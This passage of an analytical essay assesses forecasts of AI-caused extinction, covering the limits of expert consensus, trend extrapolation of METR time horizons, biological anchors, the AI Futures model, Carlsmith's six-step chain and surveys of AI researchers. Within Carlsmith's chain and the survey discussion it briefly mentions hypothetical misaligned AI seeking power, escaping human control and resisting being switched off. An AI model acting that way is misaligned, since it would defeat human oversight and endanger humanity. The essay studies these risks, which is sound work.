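σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For n people with unrelated errors it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

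n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| People asked (N) | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 97 | 10 | 2.0 |

The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/r, however many take part. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same limit for equally correlated experts.

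The last row uses the number of AI researchers who responded to Grace and colleagues' survey. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, all 2,778 would count as about 10 independent judgments, as would the 1,321 whose answers on extinction Kauk re-examined. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for this question and it can't be estimated from these answers alone. An error that everyone shares moves all the answers in the same direction without changing the gaps between them, so even answers that range from 0% to 70% may contain a large shared error. Estimating the correlation would require the same people's answers to many questions whose outcomes are known.

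People who see each other's predictions tend to make more similar ones, and *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites evidence that the group's accuracy can fall. But Miller points out that scientists who criticise each other and divide up the work can reach better-supported conclusions than they would alone. Discussion can also improve each person's forecast while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose ten people have unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, so that the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.95. If discussion reduces each person's standard deviation to 2 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, the standard deviation for the average rises to about 1.5. Discussion is most valuable when it brings in evidence that the group did not already have.

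### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents were once joined and had since drifted apart. This would explain why the coastlines fit together, why similar fossils and rocks occur on opposite sides of oceans, and why some regions once had very different climates. European geologists were fairly receptive, but most American geologists rejected the idea, and some called it unscientific. By the early 1970s continental drift was part of plate tectonics, the central theory of the earth sciences.

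Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, rejects the usual explanation that Americans opposed the theory because nobody could say what moved the continents. The British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock below, which carry the continents along. This is close to the modern account. His papers were widely read, but American opposition continued.

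Oreskes gives three reasons why American geologists rejected continental drift. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the observations, and Wegener seemed to have chosen a theory first and then looked for support. Drift also conflicted with the American model of how the Earth's crust floats on the denser rock below, which had predicted measurements across the United States very accurately. Finally, geologists were used to interpreting the past by the present. They assumed, for example, that fossils of tropical animals marked a tropical climate, and drift cast doubt on that kind of inference.

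Other historians put more weight on the lack of good tests. They have a point, because the decisive evidence came from the sea floor decades later. It was reasonable to doubt continental drift in 1930, but not to call it unscientific. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the papers against Wegener at a 1926 American symposium were too weak to justify rejecting drift.

The American geologists easily met Miller's first condition because they shared terms and standards, though those standards were a large part of the problem. They did worse on the second condition. In 1933 two geologists explained the matching fossils by proposing that strips of land had once linked the continents and then sunk. The only evidence for these links was the fossils, but the idea was popular, and a thorough 1937 survey of the evidence for drift had little effect in North America. The consensus was also largely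 American. Few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, according to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, so few were studying the problems that drift would solve. A careful outsider in 1937 could have seen that the agreement was weak evidence against drift, though they could not have known that continents move.

The debate reopened in the 1950s, when British physicists studying magnetism in rocks found signs that the continents had moved. In the early 1960s three scientists predicted that the ocean floor should have parallel stripes of opposite magnetism if new sea floor was forming and spreading outwards while the Earth's magnetic field reversed from time to time. By 1966 American and British researchers had found the stripes, partly in data collected for the US Navy.

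### Does the record of error discredit consensus?

People who distrust a current consensus often cite past errors by experts. For example, doctors once prescribed arsenic for stomach complaints, and some scientists believed that higher education would use up the energy women needed to have children.

Oreskes discusses several such cases in her book *Why Trust Science?*. She argues in part that some of these theories met more opposition than people remember, and that journalists misrepresented the science in other cases. A reviewer in Australian Book Review called her arguments "at best ineffective". The criticism has some merit, because if a defender of science can decide after each failure that there was never a proper consensus, no failure can count against consensus. Miller's conditions avoid this problem only if people apply them to what was known at the time. For continental drift, what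 was known then was enough to raise doubts about the consensus.

A list of cases where the expert consensus was wrong doesn't show how often it is wrong. Estimating that rate also requires counting the cases where the consensus was right and the dissenters were wrong, and hardly anyone remembers those dissenters. Geology has examples of both. Wegener was right against most American geologists, but the eminent British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys rejected plate tectonics until he died, long after the evidence had settled the matter. Past errors are a good reason not to treat any consensus as certain, but rejecting a particular one, as Oreskes argues, requires some reason to think it is mistaken.

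### Human-caused climate change

Climate scientists meet the first condition well on the narrow claim that humans are warming the planet. They share definitions and units, and the IPCC gives numerical meanings to words such as "likely".

They also do well on the second. Thermometers, tree rings, ice cores, boreholes and coral reefs all show warming. These records alone can't show the cause, but the physics of CO2 and the cooling of the upper atmosphere point to greenhouse gases rather than the sun. Oreskes notes that someone could reject every climate model and still accept the conclusion.

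Diversity is more open to argument. The IPCC's authors come from many countries and disciplines, but a critic could reply that most depend on public money and that people who worry about the environment are more likely to enter the field. Hawks's point about shared training and funding applies here too. The best answer is that people with different interests accept the central claim. Even the five researchers behind the US Energy Department's 2025 critique accept that CO2 warms the climate. Pointing out that some critics of climate science have taken money from oil companies is a weaker answer, because that is a reason to check their work but doesn't show that the consensus is right.

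### Extinction caused by AI

For AI, researchers' answers to Grace and colleagues' question varied so much that it is unclear whether there is a consensus to explain. At most, we can say that many of the researchers think the risk is too large to ignore.

Even that limited agreement does poorly on social calibration. AI researchers share technical terms, but they have no accepted standard for deciding whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 20%. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is also open to interpretation. One respondent may count a future in which people live comfortably under the rule of machines, while another may not. The philosopher Steve Fuller, whom Miller discusses, uses opinion polls as the standard example of accidental agreement, because pollsters do not check that everyone has understood the question the same way.

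Consilience is harder to judge. People who think the risk is high point to the pace of progress, to the behaviour of existing systems in experiments, and to general arguments about machines that pursue goals. One of these could fail while the others held, but they all rely on extrapolating from existing systems to much more capable ones, and nobody has been able to test that extrapolation. Other researchers look at the same evidence and conclude that the risk is tiny. The case for AI risk has much less consilience than climate science, although experiments could strengthen or weaken parts of it.

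The survey covered people who had published at leading AI venues, so many of them have similar training and read the same papers. Their interests are mixed. A researcher at an AI company may want the technology to seem safe or powerful. People who think AI is very dangerous may avoid the field or join it to work on safety. When someone whose career depends on AI says that it could be catastrophic, the warning deserves extra weight because it goes against that person's interest. But we can't assume that these influences cancel out, since in the ulcer case they all pushed the same way.

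Agreement among AI researchers is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists. Miller stresses, though, that a claim can be true, and people can have good reasons to believe it, even when expert agreement adds no further support. Judging whether 5% is too high or too low requires looking at the reasoning behind it.

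## What a forecast rests on when there is no established model

Forecasters who have no established model usually base their numbers on a trend, a count of similar cases, a model with guessed inputs, a chain of argument, or intuition. These sources fail in different ways, so a reader who knows which one a forecaster used knows what to check.

| Basis | What has to be true | What would show it wrong | How far ahead to trust it |
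|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Whatever drives the trend continues | New measurements leave the line | About as long as the trend has already lasted, or less if its cause is running out |
| Base rate (how often something happened in similar cases) | The new case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter | An important difference, or an equally good set of cases with a very different rate | As long as the conditions behind the old cases last |
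| Model with guessed inputs | The structure is right and the guesses are close | Later measurements of the inputs | Until small errors in growth rates have compounded into large ones |
| Chain of argument | Each probability is close and no route is missing | An early step that turns out differently, or an overlooked route | No fixed limit, but no further than its weakest step |
| Intuition | The person has had feedback on similar judgments | A poor record on similar questions | Only as far as that record reaches |

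The limits in the last column are rules of thumb. Most forecasts also mix several of these bases, and a sophisticated model may depend mainly on one guessed number.

### Extending a trend

The most closely watched trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI systems on the same tasks. They then calculated each system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the system completes half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the system takes.

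Between 2019 and early 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the horizon is h now and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

h × 2^(t/d)

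Starting from 27 hours, the two doubling times give very different futures:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| 7 months | about 90 hours | about 290 hours |

After two years, the slower trend reaches about seven weeks of full-time work and the faster one reaches well over a year. Both trends simply extend METR's measurements, and the forecaster has to decide which stretch of the past to extend.

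The measurements also have problems. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any milestone by only about four months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would be more damaging because it could make the doubling time itself wrong.

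Equal proportional increases in task length may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's chart can make them look equally hard.

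A trend measured on some kinds of task may not hold for others. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train their systems on them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the horizon implied by the trend was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting one measure into another, and some workplace tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to apply the "27 hours" figure to ordinary office work, though it doesn't refute the trend on METR's own tasks.

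A trend forecast is at least easy to check. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought the forecast was much too low. But the 95% range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best systems apart.

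Nobody has a tested explanation for how fast horizons double. The faster pace dates from about 2024, so extending it by a year is reasonable, but extending it by ten years assumes that its causes will last several times longer than the pace has been observed. Extending METR's trend, however far, also doesn't give a probability of extinction. A forecaster would need a further argument about what very capable systems would do.

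### Counting similar cases

Someone planning a railway can look up how far other railways went over budget. This often predicts the cost better than studying the plans, because past overruns include the effects of problems that nobody planned for. The planner has to choose which projects are comparable, but most sensible choices will give broadly similar answers.

For extinction caused by AI, sensible choices of comparison give very different estimates. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has not happened in n trials as 1/(n + 2). If the trials are 50 major technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, the rule gives about 2% for the next one. If they are 1,000 significant inventions, it gives 0.1%. Someone who thinks of humans as one more mammal could start from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, roughly a million years, and get 1 in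 10,000 per century from all causes. Others start from what happened to animals, or to human societies, when a more capable rival arrived, and get a much higher estimate.

The disagreement is about whether AI is more like a steam engine or a rival species, so past cases can't show which comparison is right. The choice of comparison largely determines the forecast. The count of past technologies is also limited as evidence, because if one of them had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count it.

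### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when AI would be able to transform the world. The method, known as biological anchors, needed an estimate of the computation required to train such a system and a forecast of when somebody could afford it.

For the first, Cotra used the human brain as a guide. A system on that scale might have about 10^15 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. GPT-3, the leading model of the day, had about 10^11. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated from earlier results in machine learning that training such a system would take about H × 10^30 calculations. H, the "horizon" (different from METR's), is how many seconds the system has to wait to learn whether an action worked. The total is 10^30 if one second is enough and about 3 × 10^37 if the system needs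 a year. Cotra took a weighted average of several such anchors, one of which was all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution.

GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 calculations to train. With steady growth, the wait is

years = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth)

Computation here means "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips. If an algorithm halves the calculations needed for the same result, effective computation doubles.

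The full model was more elaborate than this formula, and its median date was in the early 2050s. That now looks late to most people who follow the subject, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the problem mainly to one input. Cotra forecast that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's later figures put the growth at 10.7-fold. Spending and chip prices were close to what Cotra expected. Cotra also expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall. Closing a gap of a factor of 10^12 takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

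The 30% came mostly from a single paper. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this figure, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined problem than on a broad one. Later work found the opposite, because the easy gains on an old problem run out. Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model got the least research.

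In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version in 2025, the date became 2030. Only inputs such as the growth figures have been tested, since nobody has yet seen the event itself. Correcting them doesn't show that the rest of the method is sound, because the estimate of the computation needed could also be wrong in a way that nobody can check yet.

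Cotra's model also gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who had pointed this out, blamed Cotra's use of single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had entered a wide range for algorithmic progress, the result would also have had a wide range, and readers could have seen which guess mattered most.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about whether the date came from the inputs. One suggested that a forecaster who feels pressure to reach a respectable answer will adjust some input until the model gives one. The blog's author replied that only one suitable study of algorithms existed at the time, which left little room for adjustment. The reader answered that there had been plenty of room, since Cotra later shortened the forecast by changing about five other things. Nobody can tell whether a particular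 forecaster did this, but forecasters can guard against it by writing down their inputs before they see the output.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a model derived from these models. It simulates how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The group revised it three times in 2026, which makes it unusually easy to see how the group's guesses affect the forecast dates.

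An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update drew on new measurements and shorter estimates of METR's doubling time, but part of the change was a judgment about what an Automated Coder requires. After being impressed by a new model, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought it would need, measured at 80% reliability, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at his new doubling time of four months.

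By August the authors had come to see this as a serious weakness, since no one knows what time horizon a full replacement for programmers would need, or whether any finite one would do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

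months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 now, 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The ratio is 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one guess at a time gives these dates:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's guess) | 5 months | May 2028 |
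| 2 | 3.5 months (from surveys of Anthropic staff) | November 2027 |
| 4 (average in an April survey of Anthropic staff) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 (about the lowest Kokotajlo thought plausible) | 5 months | April 2030 |

The last two rows differ by more than two and a half years because people disagree about how much AI helps programmers now. Programmers may be poor judges of this, and careful measurements are scarce.

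Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave about the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same person supplied the guesses for all three. The authors said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but disclosed that Eli Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before setting its inputs.

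The largest revision came in November, after METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

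The model deserves some credit for being specific enough to fail a test within three months. The new forecast is harder to trust. One of its methods keeps only the simulated histories in which AI is already speeding up progress by the new amount, which gives a median of February 2027. Those were the rarest runs of a model that had just failed, and they share any omissions in that model. The forecasters also extended several simpler trends, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They said they could not draw strong conclusions about why the August model had been wrong.

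The evidence behind the revision is hard for outsiders to assess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested one in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced a new kind of training for reasoning, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic was late to the same one-off improvement, its models will keep improving at the new rate, but there is no reason to expect that rate to keep rising. The change in speed so far fits both this explanation and a continuing acceleration, and another year of data would help to tell them apart.

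### Multiplying a chain of probabilities

Forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones do not give the probability of a catastrophe. To estimate that probability, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into six steps in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the six probabilities.

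| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI that can plan and act becomes feasible | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
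| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Few people could say confidently that their probability for one of these steps should be 40% and not 50%. Yet lowering every step by ten points gives an overall estimate of 1.6%, while raising every step by ten (five for the last) gives 12.7%, nearly eight times as much. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but a general tendency towards optimism or pessimism would push all six probabilities the same way. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

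The chain is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Two people who forecast 1% and 13% may find that they agree on everything except how hard alignment is. People can also update the chain one step at a time. If the first step happens, the probability of the rest is 7.9%, even if all the other estimates stay the same.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give a low answer. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, so someone who wants a small number can get one by adding steps. People also tend to judge each step without taking the others into account. By the fourth step in Carlsmith's chain, builders have already failed to make safe systems practical, and somebody wants to use the unsafe ones. A world like that is probably careless in other ways too, so the fourth step should get a higher probability than it would on its own. The product also covers only one route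 to disaster, and any other route adds to the risk. On the other hand, someone could make safety look unlikely by describing a safe future as a chain of ten things that all have to go right.

Each of the six numbers is an intuition, as are many of the single figures that people give for the whole question. Intuition can be good evidence. A nurse who has seen thousands of patients and learned which ones got worse may notice that a patient is deteriorating before being able to say why. No one has had that kind of feedback about the end of humanity. An intuitive estimate of it deserves more weight if the person can name the considerations behind it, because others can then examine them.

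### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a rigorous argument can contain a mistake, and for very small risks the chance of a mistake may matter more than anything in the argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper written when physicists were preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider. Some people feared that its collisions might produce a tiny black hole or another object that would destroy the Earth.

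Physicists answered fears that a particle collider could destroy the Earth by noting that the planet has survived billions of years of cosmic rays hitting it at higher energies. Critics pointed out that whatever a cosmic ray produces would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas something made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Physicists then cited white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast products and have also survived.

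Suppose that such an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. That is the risk if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a risk is about one in a billion if the argument for that figure is sound. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million. The total risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the risk if the argument is sound.

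A flaw can be in the theory, in how the model applies it, or in the arithmetic, and a one-in-a-thousand chance is not too pessimistic an estimate for any of these. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react.

The result depends heavily on the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is also a guess. If that risk is also one in a billion, the total stays at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg therefore showed that nobody can justify "one in a billion" with a single argument that is less reliable than that. They did not show that the collider was dangerous.

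A second argument can help a lot. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total probability falls to about 2 in a billion. The improvement may be much smaller if the arguments share an assumption.

Most estimates of AI risk are so large that a tiny chance of error in the argument hardly matters. A 1 in 1,000 chance of error changes an estimate of 5% by almost nothing. But arguments about AI are much more likely than that to be flawed, and allowing for this can raise or lower an estimate. If an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 90%, someone who gives it a 50% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 2% should estimate 46%. Someone who is sure, based on one argument about AI's limits, that it can't be dangerous should put the risk above zero.

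### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They say such forecasts have no reference class (a set of similar events to count) and no validated theory behind them. Forecasters are left with subjective judgments, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses expressed as numbers. They also argue that a government owes its citizens reasons that people with different beliefs could accept, and should not restrict their freedom based on a hunch.

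A good forecasting record would not fully establish that a forecaster's probabilities for very rare events are accurate. Someone who says 1% about events whose true chance is one in a million worsens their expected Brier score by only about 0.0001, far too little to notice in a tournament of ordinary size. The penalty is the same for someone who says one in a million when the true chance is 1%, so the difficulty of scoring these forecasts is not evidence that they are too high.

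Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, answers this kind of objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough and that trustworthy models would be better. But a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already relying on guesses about how large the benefits and harms will be. Without a tested model, Grace argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. The survey forecasts also correct the false belief that nobody who works on AI is worried.

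A decision can imply a guess that nobody has stated. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 10,000 × p, or 1,000p, which exceeds the cost when p is above 0.1%. A government that weighs costs this way and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%.

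Grace is right that a person who refuses to name a probability is still making a bet, so the unreliability argument fails if it treats doing nothing as neutral. This doesn't show that researchers' guesses are good or that a minister should base a calculation on the 5% figure. Grace says that more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that, with no agreed reference class and no tested theory, a policy that makes sense if the risk is 5% but not if it is 2% has no solid support. Their point about legitimacy also holds despite Grace's reply, because the need for somebody to guess doesn't settle whose guess should bind everyone else. But that point applies to permission as well as restriction, since people who think the risk is serious have to live with it if the government acts on a low estimate they reject.

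In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) try to make the exact probability of extinction matter less. In their model, a planner acting for all humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might choose not to build very advanced AI at all if the risk could not be removed. The second result can reverse if growth can improve people's lives without limit. The reasoning also becomes less convincing as the probability shrinks. In the example above, raising the loss from catastrophe from 10,000 units to 10 billion lowers the threshold to one in a billion, and nobody can tell a real risk of that size from a mistake in the argument for it. At 10,000 units, people who put the risk at 1% or 10% should accept the rule, and people who put it at 1 in 100,000 should reject it.

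## What surveys of AI researchers say about risk

The 5% figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Other surveys seem to contradict it, mostly because their questions and respondents differed. In one, only 3% of researchers named extinction as their main worry, while in another the median estimate of the risk was 25%.

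### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They collected about 21,800 names, found working email addresses for 18,459 people and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They offered $50 for taking part, because a trial on a tenth of the addresses had shown that payment brought in many more replies.

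Nearly every respondent answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist one day. Grace and colleagues defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent got one of three versions of the second question at random.

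| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, assuming it exists, turns out "extremely bad" in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| "Future AI advances" cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

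Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Even among the roughly 68% who thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome.

The last row of the table is a reason not to treat these numbers as precise. It covers human extinction caused by losing control of an AI system, which is one form of the extinction from AI advances covered by the second row, so it can't be more likely. Yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, and the 2022 round had the same pattern. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong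 probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. The time limit made almost no difference, either because researchers expect nearly all of the danger to come within a century or because they paid little attention to the limit.

The median was the same in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers who answered the 2016 question about high-level machine intelligence gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also reports a median of 5%, from a survey of 738 researchers. It notes that Zhang and colleagues found 2% with a similar question.

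A stable median can hide a change of opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. People like round numbers, and when many of them answer exactly 5%, the median can stay there even as other answers change. It isn't clear that researchers became less worried, because the mean for the more direct question about extinction hardly changed (15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023).

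The latest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with responses from 2024. The subtitle describes the researchers' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that they again expected advanced AI sooner than in the previous round. Even these responses are two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

### Other people and other questions

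In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open question about what worried them most. A member of the team read thousands of the replies and sorted them into categories. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose headline includes the answer "Our survey suggests not", reports that extinction was not among the ten most common concerns and that only 3% of researchers said they were most worried about it.

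AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey's methods. Only 4% of the people contacted replied, the UCL team chose whom to contact in a way outsiders can't check, and it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. These complaints are reasonable, although Grace runs the rival survey and has an interest in the comparison. However, they give little reason to think that extinction is a common main worry among researchers. Even if those who worried most about extinction were only a third as likely as others to reply, their true share would be about 8%.

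Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts covered their knowledge of AI safety as well as their beliefs. Field found two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is central to many arguments that AI is dangerous. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

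Field's result suggests that many AI experts, both those who dismiss the risk and those who accept it, have not studied the main arguments about it. It is weaker evidence that sceptics would worry more if they knew those arguments. Some might, but people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their lack of concern may be why they don't know the arguments.

Interviews can explore people's reasons in more depth than surveys, but they cover far fewer people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that AI progress would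 become explosive. The company researchers may know more about what the newest systems can do, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations. The most common concerns were that a few people would gain too much power and that progress would speed up out of public view. These are different risks from extinction, though either could make it more likely.

Estimates are much higher among people whose careers focus on the danger. In February 2026, attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) was 2033.

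These 59 people have probably thought about the question more than almost anyone else, but they are also at the summit because they think the risk is high. Someone who studied the subject for a year and concluded that the risk was 0.1% would probably have moved on to other work. The 25% therefore can't show that studying the arguments leads people to high estimates.

The audience at a public event at Harvard University was even more worried. Before the discussion began, the organisers asked attendees a lightly adapted version of the ESPAI extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% band and a mean of 50.5%. Changes to the wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the difference from ESPAI. But attendees had chosen to come to an event about AI and existential risk, which could explain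 much of the difference. Someone who mixed up these groups could truthfully report that "people who follow AI closely" put the risk at 5%, 25% or 50%.

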